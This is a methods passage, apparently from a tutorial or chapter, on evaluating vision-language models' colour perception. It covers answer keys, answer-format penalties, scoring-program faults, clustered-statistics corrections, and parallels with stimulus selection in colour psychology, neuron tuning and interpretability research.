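Extending the exclusion margin to discarded names would deal with brown, but if brown were centred at 70° or 75°, a 20° margin would remove all 16 candidates between orange and yellow. For green and blue, the experimenter would need to use the calibration data to measure the margin from the edge of each name's range. But keeping only angles with consistently named neighbours selects easy items again, so the experimenter should report how many angles the rule removed and limit the claim to the ones that remain.

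Human naming data provide an answer key that doesn't depend on the model. Bae and colleagues place the boundary between two neighbouring colours at the hue people are equally likely to call by either name, so it need not lie midway between them. In their experiment, people named most hues consistently but were evenly split on a few.

Shamoi and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger group. They asked 1,071 people to choose between two names for each of 45 hues. Agreement was above 95% for at least 17 hues, but only 78.4% at hue 251 and 51.6% at hue 54. If the majority's answer counted as the correct one, nearly half of these people would be wrong at hue 54, so a model should not have to score 100% there. The experimenter could instead give each answer partial credit equal to the share of people who chose it, and score individual people the same way for comparison.

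Using human data still requires deciding what counts as the same name. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* reports consistency of 65.6% for green samples, 45.9% for red and 39.1% for yellow. It counts "lime" and a Russian term for lettuce-green as separate categories from green. Counting both as green would raise the green figure to 83.2%. The samples also varied in saturation and brightness within each hue, so these percentages can't be applied directly to angles on a color wheel.

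An answer key based on physical distance avoids colour names. The experimenter can ask which of two squares is closer in colour to a third and calculate the answer from their hue angles. But equal steps in hue don't always look equally large. According to *The subjective metric of remembered colors*, the widths of people's colour categories may depend on the choice of coordinates, though the positions of their centres and boundaries do not.

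An experimenter can check whether names still influence such judgments. *Interactions Between Visual Working Memory, Attention, and Color Categories* used pairs of colours equally far from a target in hue angle, one in the target's category and the other across a category boundary. If a model consistently judges the colour across the boundary to be less similar to the target, its answers depend on category as well as distance.

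Distance can also be measured from people's choices, as in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), which compares 162 models with human players of a board game about colour. In a baseline test with nonsense, 44 of the models defaulted to a specific colour. Such a default would score well whenever the target was nearby, so a distance key needs a similar baseline test.

Another option is continuous report, in which the observer gives a position on the wheel and the score is the angular error. This method needs no boundaries and, unlike the nearest-anchor key, can detect a system that stores only the six anchor colours. If that system always reported the nearest anchor, its error would average 15° over the 96 candidate angles and grow with distance from the anchor. A system that tracked hue accurately would have small errors at every angle, while random guessing would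 give an average error of 90°.

But categories still influence continuous reports. Bae and colleagues had people click on a colour wheel to match a square. Responses shifted towards the centres of colour categories by an average of 2.8° when the square stayed in view and 5.6° when people had to remember it for 0.9 seconds. *The subjective metric of remembered colors* also found that people remembered yellow and orange hues more accurately than violet and blue ones, so a single error limit for the whole wheel would be stricter for some hues than for others.

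Vision-language models can also fail to turn what they encode into a correct answer. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on which numbered dot a line pointed to. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots on one question and 5.6 on another, while a linear probe of its vision encoder was off by only 0.7. Large errors in reported hue angles could likewise arise because the model uses numbers poorly. An experimenter could instead put a ring of labelled colour patches in the image and ask which patch matches, after checking that the model can read the labels.

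Reporting results under two of these keys is useful if the experimenter fixes both in advance. A human naming key and a calibration key would make a good pair, because the first measures agreement with people and the second measures consistency with the model's own names. The report should give the score under each key, the score at angles where the keys agree, and a list of the angles where they disagree. A model that does well under the calibration key but badly under the human one uses stable names that differ from people's, so a low score under the human key alone would not show that the model fails to represent hue.

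## Reading a held-out result

Even with a fixed answer key, a model's score on held-out trials can depend on things other than its grasp of hue, such as the wording of the options or a fault in the scoring program. The running example's main result is good to practise on because it consists of five scores for the same 173 held-out trials. Each trial keeps the same image, location and six alternatives, in the same order, across the five scores, and only the description of the alternatives changes.

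These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-4B with the image in the prompt. Guessing would give 16.7%.

| Answer format | How one alternative might look | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words | yellow | 84.4% |
| Numbered words | 1 = yellow | 83.8% |
| Hue angles with words attached | 1 = 95 (yellow) | 77.5% |
| Hue angles, explained once | 1 = 95, with a sentence earlier in the prompt that pairs each angle with its word | 53.8% |
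| Hue angles alone | 1 = 95 | 21.8% |

Numbering the words so that the model replies with a digit instead of a word lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, so trouble with writing digits can't explain the lower scores. Accuracy falls another 6.3 points when a hue angle is put in front of each word, even though the model could ignore the angle. It falls a further 23.7 points when the words move from the list into a single explanatory sentence. The prompt still contains everything the model needs, but the model now has to connect each angle with its word or compare the angles directly. Without that sentence, accuracy is close to chance.

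The main comparison is between numbered words and hue angles explained once, because the reply is a digit in both. The difference is 30.1 points before rounding. Prompt length alone can't explain it, because deleting the explanatory sentence shortens the prompt and lowers the score.

Every row uses the same images, which matters a lot for a claim about what the model represents. The 84.4% with words shows that the model can tell colours apart, but an experimenter who used only hue angles might have concluded from the 21.8% that it hardly can.

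Frontera Del Valle also ran every trial in a second way. The model processed the image first, then received the question as text, with only its stored internal states to work from. When hue angles were explained once, accuracy was 63.2%, more than 9 points higher than with the image in the prompt, and the paper doesn't explain why. The other four scores changed by less than 3 points. The stored states include the ones the model computed from the image, so this doesn't test memory in the human sense.

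### The penalty in other models

The author repeated the comparison with four other models, each with its own calibrated words. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect.

| Model | Points above chance with words | Points lost with hue angles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.7 | 30.1 | 9 × 10⁻³³ |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | at least 38.2 | 23.9 | 0.0009 |
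| InternVL3-2B | at least 38.2 | 19.7 | 0.016 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.8 | no significant change | 1.0 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 12.9 | not interpreted | – |

SmolVLM-2B also showed no penalty, but it missed the 20-point capability gate. It could barely do the task with words, so its score had little room to drop with hue angles.

LLaVA-1.5-7B barely passed. Its score corresponds to 22 correct answers out of 48. With 21, it would have been 18.75 points above the 25% chance level, which is below the gate. Its scores in the two formats differed by 2.1 points, or one trial.

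That is weak evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B has no penalty. If its paired answers vary about as much as Qwen3-VL-4B's, the standard error of the difference is nearly 8 points, so a real penalty of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Even if the model had been reduced to guessing, its score would have dropped by only 20.8 points. The three models with a penalty would pass any gate up to 38.2 points, so the finding about them doesn't depend on setting the gate at 20. The claim that one capable model has no penalty does depend on that setting, because a gate of 21 points would exclude LLaVA-1.5-7B.

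The gate also has to use the same scoring method as the comparison. The author first used a different method for the gate, which let in models whose comparison relied on a measurement with no signal even in the control condition, and then corrected this.

### Does the answer depend on the right square?

Each image contains four squares, so a model might do fairly well by naming a prominent colour without regard to the location in the question. To test this, the author made pairs of images that differ only in that two colours have changed places. Suppose one image has green at top-left and blue at bottom-right, and the other has them the other way round. The experimenter measures how strongly the model prefers "green" to "blue" and compares the two images:

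1. When the question is about top-left, the preference for green should fall from the first image to the second.
2. When it is about bottom-right, the preference should rise.
3. When it is about a third location, whose colour is the same in both images, the preference should not change.

Both images contain the same four colours, so the preference of a model that ignores location should stay the same whichever location the question names. A general bias towards the word "green" doesn't change the comparison either, because it affects both images equally.

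The reported statistic is the difference between the changes at the two swapped locations, scaled by the spread of the model's scores for the options. It was 9.27 with colour words, 8.99 with numbered words, 8.22 with words attached to the angles, 6.34 with angles explained once and 1.08 with angles alone. At the third location, the change stayed between −0.55 and 0.34 in every format. The answers therefore depend on the colour at the right location when the format uses words. That dependence is weak with hue angles alone, so badly formatted replies aren't the only reason for the low score there.

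The swap can't measure how finely the model represents hue. A system that represented only six colours would pass if it used the right square and chose the colour closest to that square's hue.

### Does the model use the angles at all?

Accuracy is 77.5% when each hue angle has the correct color word attached. To test whether the words help the model use the angles, the author attached the wrong words. For a yellow square, one option might read "95 (blue)" and another "310 (yellow)". Every angle and every word still appears once, but no pair is correct.

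The model chose the option with the correct word 75.1% of the time and the one with the correct angle 5.1% of the time. It had been relying on the words, so the 77.5% result provides almost no information about its use of hue angles.

The simplest reading is that the model ignores the angles. Frontera Del Valle goes further and concludes that the model actively avoids the correct angle, because 5.1% is far below the 16.7% expected from guessing. But 16.7% is the wrong comparison for a model that mostly follows words. If the model picks the correct word 75.1% of the time, an even split of the remaining 24.9% gives each of the other five options about 5.0%. The option with the correct angle was chosen about as often as the other wrong words. The same holds when a sentence in the prompt gives the mismatched pairs once. The model then followed the word 61.7% of the time and the angle 8.2%, and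 an even split of the remaining 38.3% would give 7.7%.

The test can detect a format that the model reads. When coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999 contradicted the English name for a location in a photograph, Qwen3-VL-4B followed the coordinates in 45.0% of trials and the name in 14.0%.

### Faults in the scoring program

Besides the wrong answer keys, the author found four faults that made capable models look incapable. Some of them involve how the program scored models that ran locally. It compared the probabilities the model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of each allowed answer, instead of waiting for a complete answer.

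- SmolVLM-2B scored between 16% and 30% in every colour format. It was answering "Green" with a capital letter and a space in front, while the program looked up the probability of "green", which is a different token.
- For SmolVLM-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, every numbered answer begins with the same token, a space. The first token therefore can't distinguish the options, and any score based on it is meaningless.
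- In the comparison across models, the program recorded each answer's position in the shuffled list but compared it with the correct answer's position in the unshuffled one. Four models scored at chance with colour words as a result.
- One commercial model returned nothing in ten out of ten calls. It had a limit of eight tokens and spent them all on reasoning before it reached an answer.

None of these faults was visible in the scores. Four models scored at chance, so they simply looked weak. The numbered formats still worked, which made the poor scores look even more like a property of the models. The author found the problems by reading the models' outputs.

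A model can fail the capability gate because it lacks the ability or because the program can't recognise its answers, so the first response to a failure should be to read some raw output.

The author's audit programs now recompute every score from the raw output and check that the option marked as correct names the target in the prompt. They also don't score a set of answers that the model doesn't use. Scoring the first token and scoring the complete answer agree on 97% to 100% of trials where both methods apply.

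Those checks mostly catch scores that are too low. To catch scores that are too high, the audit pairs each answer with the wrong trial and requires accuracy to fall to chance. This is worth doing because people tend to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them. All the faults the author reports made a model look worse than it was.

Unreadable answers should be counted separately from wrong ones, because they may still contain the right location. In the photograph test, Gemini's penalty for pixel coordinates is 15.5 points if unreadable answers count as wrong and 11.1 points if they are excluded. Both figures are legitimate, but only the first includes failures to give a readable answer.

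### How much evidence the trials contain

The p-value of 9 × 10⁻³³ comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs of answers where one format was right and the other wrong. There were 194 such pairs, and numbered words gave the right answer in 175. If the format made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. The test uses 519 pairs, three from each of 173 trials, and the test with mismatched words uses 692 answers, four from each trial. The percentages in the main table also seem to pool several answers per trial, because 113 correct answers out of 519 gives 21.8% and no number out of 173 does.

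All these answers also come from only 24 hue angles, and answers at the same angle tend to be alike. The seven angles with wrong answer keys are an extreme case, because a wrong key affects every trial at its angle.

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In an experiment, people might respond faster to a few nouns than to a few verbs because of the particular words chosen, even if they don't process nouns faster in general. Treating the words as a fixed effect limits the conclusion to those words. To draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, the analysis has to treat the words as a random sample, so that the uncertainty includes the chance of having drawn unusual ones.

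Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that ignoring variation between stimuli can make some standard tests produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli together.

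Collecting more data on the same stimuli doesn't make up for having too few stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) simulated brain-imaging experiments with moderate variation between stimuli. Allowing for that variation in the analysis reduced standardised effects by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli.

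For colour, the equivalent of more participants is more images at the same angles. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what those images are worth. Let m be the average number of answers per angle and ρ (rho) the correlation between answers at the same angle, meaning the share of the total variation that lies between angles. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

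> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. If the 24 angles appeared equally often, 173 trials give about 7.2 trials per angle. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.86, and the 173 trials carry about as much information as 60 independent answers.

| Assumed correlation | 173 answers are worth | 519 answers are worth |
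|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | 519 |
| 0.1 | 107 | 169 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 46 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |

At a correlation of 0.3, tripling the number of answers raises the effective sample size only from 60 to 72, and adding more images at the same angles could never raise it above 80.

The paper doesn't report the correlation, so 0.3 is an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures for a benchmark with 250 groups of about ten questions, where each group is one maths problem in several languages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The correlation can be much higher, as in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, where it was about 0.9 for questions based on the same rule.

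Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer, may increase the correlation in the colour experiment. Miller points out that it turns a 60% chance of being right into a certainty and a 40% chance into certain failure. In his example with true-or-false questions, this triples the variation between questions. Different images of the same angle won't always get the same answer, but greedy decoding should have a similar effect on them.

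### Does the 30-point difference survive?

The same formula works for the difference between two formats, but the correlation has to be that of the paired differences, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). The published counts are enough for a rough calculation:

| Assumption about the 519 pairs | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
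|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2.3 points | 25 to 35 points |
| Correlation of 0.3 within an angle | 6.3 points | 17 to 43 points |
| Each angle counts as one observation | 10.9 points | 8 to 53 points |

The difference is still distinguishable from zero under the most pessimistic assumption, with a p-value of about 0.01. Its size is much less certain than the original p-value suggests.

Some of the other results are less certain. Accuracy with hue angles alone is 5.1 points above chance. That is about three standard errors if the 519 answers are independent, but only slightly more than one if they carry as much information as 72 independent answers. The p-value of 0.016 for InternVL3-2B comes from 71 trials. It would rise to roughly 0.06 if those trials also used 24 angles and answers for the same angle had a correlation of 0.3.

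With the individual answers, an experimenter wouldn't need to assume a correlation and could resample the angles:

1. Keep all the answers at each angle together, in both formats.
2. Draw 24 angles at random from the 24, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the formats over the angles drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

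This treats the angle as the unit of evidence, however many images it has. With few angles, the intervals still tend to be slightly too narrow, by about 7% for 24 well-behaved angle averages. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these standard errors gave intervals with the wrong coverage in small simulated datasets, and they recommend Bayesian models in which each group has its own accuracy. A simpler option is to average the differences at each angle and run an ordinary t-test on the 24 averages.

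There is also a version of McNemar's test for grouped pairs, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes and attributes to Durkalski and colleagues. If dₖ is the average difference at angle k, the test statistic is:

> χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ²

This cannot exceed the number of angles, and it reaches that maximum only when the difference is the same at every angle. With 24 angles, the smallest possible p-value is about one in a million, so this test cannot produce a p-value of 10⁻³³, however many images the experimenter shows.

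Even 24 may be too high a count, because the angles come from bands around six anchors, and those near the same anchor share a correct answer. If Qwen3-VL-4B handles greens well and oranges badly, its results may depend more on the six colour names than on the 24 separate angles. An experimenter can check this by leaving out the angles around one anchor at a time and seeing how much the difference changes.

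The easiest remedy is to use more angles, which requires no extra images. If the author had spread the same 173 trials evenly over all 96 candidate angles, they would have been equivalent to about 139 independent trials, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between trials at the same angle.

### What a high score leaves open

Even if the experimenter has done all this and the held-out score is still high, the model is choosing from words that it uses consistently, because the answer words came from calibration, as the anchors did. Asking the model to name the held-out colours freely would be a harder test, and would have revealed the missing "brown" at once. The score also doesn't measure how the model does on the one-third of off-grid angles that lie more than 20° from any anchor.

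Accurate naming also doesn't show how the model's internal states represent hue. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a simple example with four artificial neurons that respond to positions on a circle. The positions at which the neurons respond most strongly are 90° apart. Shifting all four of these preferred positions around the circle by the same amount gives a different code. For stimuli at four evenly spaced positions, one version of the code has no overlap between the responses to different stimuli, while another has substantial overlap between neighbours. A suitable readout can still recover the exact position from either version. Two models could therefore name every hue identically but represent the similarity between hues differently.

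### What a low score leaves open

A model may encode the property and still answer wrongly. Section 1 gave an example with objects in photographs, and counting provides similar evidence. *RepProbe* (2026) trained a linear probe on the internal state from which a video model produces the first token of its answer. The probe recovered the number of repeated actions much more accurately than the model reported it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) tested four vision-language models and found that probes for the correct count reached their best accuracy in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer. The correct count therefore seems to be available well before the model produces a different one.

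An experimenter could look for hue in the same way after a low held-out score, but the probe needs its own controls. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* recommends training a second probe on random labels. For colour, each angle would get a random label that stays the same across its images. The model can't have learned those labels, so if the second probe does well on new images of the same angles, the probe has memorised the labels. The difference between the two probes' accuracies is more informative than either accuracy alone.

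The pattern of mistakes can explain a low score too. In the photograph test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.0% with English position names but only 5.0% with coordinates from 0 to 999, which is below the chance rate of 11.1%. The model's developers had trained it on pixel coordinates. On 53.0% of trials it chose the option that would have been closest to the object if the numbers had been pixels, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. It had apparently found the object and misread the units. (The author tried ten other explanations before this one, but the effect is too large to be a product of that search.)

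### Combining the anchor and held-out scores

In the table below, a score is high if it passes the capability gate and its interval, calculated by angle, stays well above chance. The conclusions assume that the experimenter has checked the scoring program against raw output.

| Score at anchors | Score at held-out angles | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model's colour names extend beyond the selected angles to the range of hues tested. This rules out a model that knows only the anchors and guesses elsewhere, but not one that compares each colour with a few stored examples. |
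| High | Low | The model handles the selected colours. There is no support for a wider claim, but the model may still represent hue if the answer key is wrong or no available word fits. |
| Low | High | No conclusion yet. The anchors should be the easier stimuli, so the likeliest causes are a fault in the scoring, a difference between the two sets of images or prompts, or too few angles. |
| Low | Low | No conclusion about representation. The model may lack the ability, misread the answer format or fail to locate the square. |

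Two high scores can still differ substantially. In the running example, accuracy falls from 99% to 84%. The wider claim still holds in such a case, but a report should cite only the held-out score for how well the model does away from its anchors.

The evidence fits the claim that Qwen3-VL-4B, when choosing from its own colour words, picks the nearest anchor's word for about 84% of squares whose hue lies 10° to 20° from an anchor. If the 173 trials are equivalent to about 60 independent ones, the 95% interval is about 75% to 94%. The claim covers plain squares at one lightness, scored with the registered answer key, including at the seven angles where that key was wrong.

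## Other experiments that choose stimuli by response

Researchers chose stimuli by response long before anyone tested a vision-language model. Psychologists did it with colours, neuroscientists do it with images, and researchers who study the internals of language models do it with text. For each experiment, it helps to ask whose response determined the selection and what the researchers concluded.

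| Experiment | What researchers select | Whose response decides | Claim at risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour memory | The best examples of colour names | People who name colours | Some colours are more memorable for everyone | Equally distinguishable colours, and speakers with different categories |
| Tuning of a neuron | The neuron's preferred angle | The same neuron, often on the same trials | The neuron is selective | New trials, or a measure that uses every angle |
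| Explaining a network unit | The inputs that activate it most | The unit | The unit represents one concept | Several datasets, random directions and inputs from the whole activation range |
| Probing a model | Items the model gets right | The probed model | The probe works in general | Scores on the dropped items |
| Comparing models | Items on which the models disagree | The models | A model is accurate | Randomly drawn items |

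Selecting stimuli by response is a sensible way to find something worth testing. It does no harm if the conclusion covers only the selected items and is based on new responses to them.

### Colours that people remember well

In 1972 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider reported that people remember focal colours, the best examples of colour names, better than other colours. This was true even of the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has very few basic colour terms. Those terms could hardly explain the advantage, so the finding supported the view that colour categories are universal.

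Focal colours were identified by naming, and the experiment then measured memory, so the main worry was that focal colours might differ from the others in some other way that helps memory, rather than that noise was reused. Lucy and Shweder objected in 1979 that the focal chips were also easier to tell apart from the other chips in the test array. People with a slightly inaccurate memory of a chip will still pick the right one if it is distinctive, but will make mistakes if it looks like other chips. The remedy is an array in which focal and non-focal chips are equally easy to tell apart.

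Response bias can produce the same advantage. Suppose an array has 40 chips, 8 of them focal, and people truly remember the target 10% of the time, whichever chip it was. Otherwise they guess, and 80% of their guesses land on a focal chip. They will pick the correct chip 19% of the time when it is focal and 10.6% of the time when it isn't, although their memory is the same for both. To correct for this, the experimenter has to count how often people choose focal chips when the target was something else. (A vision-language model that says "blue" whenever it is unsure would get the same undeserved bonus at its blue anchor.)

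Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, repeated and extended Heider's work with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. They used strongly coloured focal and non-focal stimuli as well as paler ones. Once they controlled for response bias, people recognised focal colours no better than the others. Focal colours also had no advantage when people learned to associate each colour with something else.

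Another control is to test people whose colour categories differ. *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories* (Davidoff and Fagot, 2010) reviews studies of the Berinmo and of the Himba in northern Namibia, whose language also has five basic colour terms. Both groups remembered good examples of their own categories better than poor ones, but had no memory advantage for the best examples of English categories. The same chip can be a good example in one language and a poor one in another, so its physical properties can't explain both results. Heider's best examples were therefore related to memory, but which colours are remembered better depends on the speaker.

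Because the running example's five models have different anchors, an experimenter could run a similar test by trying each model at every other model's anchors. If all five do well at the same angles, those colours are easy. If each does best at its own anchors, the advantage comes from selecting angles to suit that model. Calibration has already recorded three names from each model for each of those colours. If the three names agree, they can serve as the answer key. If they don't, the colour is evidently hard for that model. The pink anchors would be the most informative because they vary most between models.

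The Berinmo and Himba studies also used a simpler memory task that gives the experimenter more control over difficulty. People saw a colour and, five seconds later, chose which of two colours was identical to it. The wrong option had either the same name as the target or a different one, and the physical difference between the two options was the same in both cases. English speakers did better when the pair crossed the boundary between green and blue. Berinmo and Himba speakers didn't, because their languages don't mark that boundary, but they did better when the pair crossed a boundary between their own colour categories.

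Critics replied that people may remember a colour's name instead of the colour itself, in which case language would affect memory without affecting perception. Later researchers therefore asked people to find the odd colour among identical ones, which requires little or no memory. Russian speakers were faster when the odd colour and the others fell on opposite sides of the boundary between their words for dark and light blue. Korean speakers were faster across a boundary between yellow-green and green that English doesn't have.

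The dispute continues because some studies have found colour categories in four-month-old infants. An early one measured the difference between colours by wavelength alone. Davidoff and Fagot point out that lights of 450 and 510 nanometres may not look equally different from one of 480. Later studies controlled for this with better-spaced colours and found much the same result. Davidoff worked on the Berinmo and Himba studies. He and Fagot favour an origin in language in their review, but they concede that the infant data are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view.

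### A neuron's preferred angle

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to a bar or edge at a particular orientation. Researchers often measure this selectivity with the orientation index:

> OI = (response at the preferred angle − response at right angles to it) / response at the preferred angle

An index of 0 means no selectivity, and 1 means the neuron doesn't respond at all to the orthogonal angle. Researchers usually take the preferred angle to be the one with the largest average response, so they use the same noisy measurements to choose the angle and to calculate the index.

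Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated two neurons with ten trials per angle. One had a true orientation selectivity index of 0.77 and a measured index of 0.83. The other had no orientation tuning, but its measured index was 0.58.

As a rough example, suppose a neuron produces an average of 5 spikes per second at all eight tested orientations, and each measured average has a standard error of 1.6. The largest of the eight measured averages will be about 7.3. The orthogonal average will be about 4.7, slightly below 5 because it can't be the largest. The index is then about 0.36, entirely because of noise.

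Choosing the angle from half of the trials and measuring at that angle in the other half removes the problem. But for a weakly tuned neuron, the angle chosen from the first half will sometimes be wrong, and the index will then be too low.

Mazurek and colleagues recommend a measure that doesn't involve choosing an angle. It represents each response R(θ) as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the stimulus angle. The doubling is necessary because a bar at 0° looks the same as one at 180°. The measure is the length of the sum of the arrows, divided by the total response:

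> L = |Σ R(θ) × exp(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Equal responses at evenly spaced angles cancel out and give zero. In simulations of 100 neurons at each of 21 levels of true selectivity, the orientation index of untuned neurons reached almost 0.5, while L stayed close to zero. Changes in selectivity were also easier to detect with L. In the harder of two noise conditions, detecting a rise in the true index from 0.5 to 0.6 took 43 neurons per group with L and 100 with the orientation index.

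L still can't prove that a neuron is tuned, because random variation always gives the combined arrow some length. To check for tuning, Mazurek and colleagues calculate one combined arrow per trial, using one response at each angle, and test whether the average arrow differs from zero in two dimensions. Arrows produced by noise point in random directions and tend to cancel out. In 200,000 simulations of an untuned neuron, the test's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In a commentary on the paper, Tzvetanov (2016) welcomed the criticism of the index and argued that researchers should first report the characteristics of each neuron's tuning.

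Shuffling is another good control. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* measured responses to bars moving in eight directions, then shuffled the trial labels 100 times to see how much selectivity would appear by chance. Like calibrating a random namer, shuffling can show when noise has been reused, but not when the stimuli are easy.

Researchers had also selected the neurons. With a traditional electrode, they often showed an oriented stimulus while searching for cells and recorded from those that responded selectively. This is reasonable for studying how selective neurons work, but it can't show how common they are. Newer imaging methods remove this bias by recording all the cells in view, but that includes many weakly tuned neurons, for which the orientation index is least reliable.

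### Preferred and anti-preferred images

An orientation experiment can test the full range of angles at small intervals, but no experiment can show a neuron every possible photograph. Researchers therefore look for the images that make the neuron respond most strongly and try to infer from them what it responds to. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) studied what this approach misses, using recordings from V4, a visual area of the macaque brain that responds to features such as texture, shape and colour.

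The researchers first trained artificial networks to predict the responses of individual V4 neurons. They then ran 500,000 natural images through each model neuron and kept the ten with the highest predicted responses (preferred) and the ten with the lowest (anti-preferred). These extreme predictions could easily reflect errors in the model, so they showed the selected images to the monkey in a new recording session, together with hundreds of random ones.

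The selected images had the expected effects. For a typical neuron, the median response to preferred images was higher than 98.5% of its responses to random images, and the median response to anti-preferred images was higher than only 5.5% of them. The anti-preferred images also reduced activity below the level that followed a blank grey screen, so the low responses weren't just due to a lack of content in the images.

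That establishes that the images really are extreme. Gondur and colleagues tested separately whether knowing the extremes is enough to predict responses to ordinary images. They trained new networks to imitate the model neurons, using different sets of training images, and always tested them on the same randomly chosen held-out images:

- Training on preferred images alone worked worse than training on random images, and so did training on anti-preferred images alone.
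- With fewer than about 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than random ones.
- With enough images, random selection was best.

In ResNet50, an image-recognition network, however, 2,000 preferred images worked better than 2,000 random ones when the researchers recorded units after a step that sets negative values to zero. Adding anti-preferred images still helped considerably. Gondur and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects dogs. Someone who sees only pictures of dogs may learn how the unit responds to different breeds and sizes, but not that it ignores cats and aeroplanes.

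People had a similar difficulty. In another experiment, they guessed which of two images would produce the larger response. Seeing both preferred and anti-preferred examples beforehand helped them predict the V4 model neurons, but seeing only preferred examples was about as useful as seeing none. For ResNet50 units, preferred examples alone worked as well as both. An experimenter therefore can't assume that top examples will be equally informative about every system. (These tests used models of the V4 neurons, because real responses were too noisy for people to predict.)

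A preferred image is also preferred only among the images searched. For one model neuron, the highest response rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of images. The images with the highest responses began to resemble those from a search of 30 million only once the search reached a million.

### The examples that activate a unit most

People who study language models often explain a unit by reading the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that this can produce convincing but contradictory explanations. In sentences from the question-answering site Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that activated it most described historical events and began with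 a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out documents and other objects.

The researchers then checked how often such patterns appear. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the strongest examples or sentences chosen at random. Some of the strongest examples came from real neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer.

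| Source of the ten sentences | Sets tested | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators seldom found a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often for an arbitrary mixture as for a real neuron. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron represents the concept the pattern suggests.

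Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar internal states, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Different datasets also occupy different parts of the model's internal space, so the group of similar sentences at the extreme changes with the dataset.

They also looked beyond the extremes, checking whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering data. A pattern that holds throughout one dataset can therefore fail in another.

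*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote a particular next word and by using text from many sources. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two sources. This helps address differences between datasets, but the paper leaves activations below the maximum range to future work.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) starts from the image that activates a unit most and searches for very different images that still activate it. For 77 output units of one image network, images with very different pixels reduced activation by an average of 34%. The new images differed mainly in brightness and contrast, texture or pose, depending on the processing stage at which the researchers made them differ from the original. A unit's most activating image therefore leaves out much of what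 else activates it, but the search still concentrates on images that activate the unit strongly.

An invented example shows why weaker activations matter. Suppose a unit responds to 10,000 of a million sentences, and the 20 strongest responses are all to sentences about songs. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 are about songs, and another 3,000 sentences in the million are about songs but don't activate the unit. The explanation "songs" then fits all of the top examples but only 10% of the sentences that activate the unit, and the unit doesn't respond to 75% of the sentences about songs.

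Testing an explanation properly would require something like this:

1. Write the explanation from the strongest examples.
2. Draw new inputs at several levels of activation, including inputs that don't activate the unit.
3. Have someone who sees only the explanation predict the activation for each input.
4. Weight each level by how common it is, to estimate how well the explanation works overall.
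5. Separately, collect inputs that fit the explanation without looking at their activations, and see how many activate the unit.

Step 5 is necessary because the unit's failures to respond are rare among inputs in general. In the example, only about 3 in 1,000 silent sentences are about songs, so a random sample of them would probably include hardly any about songs.

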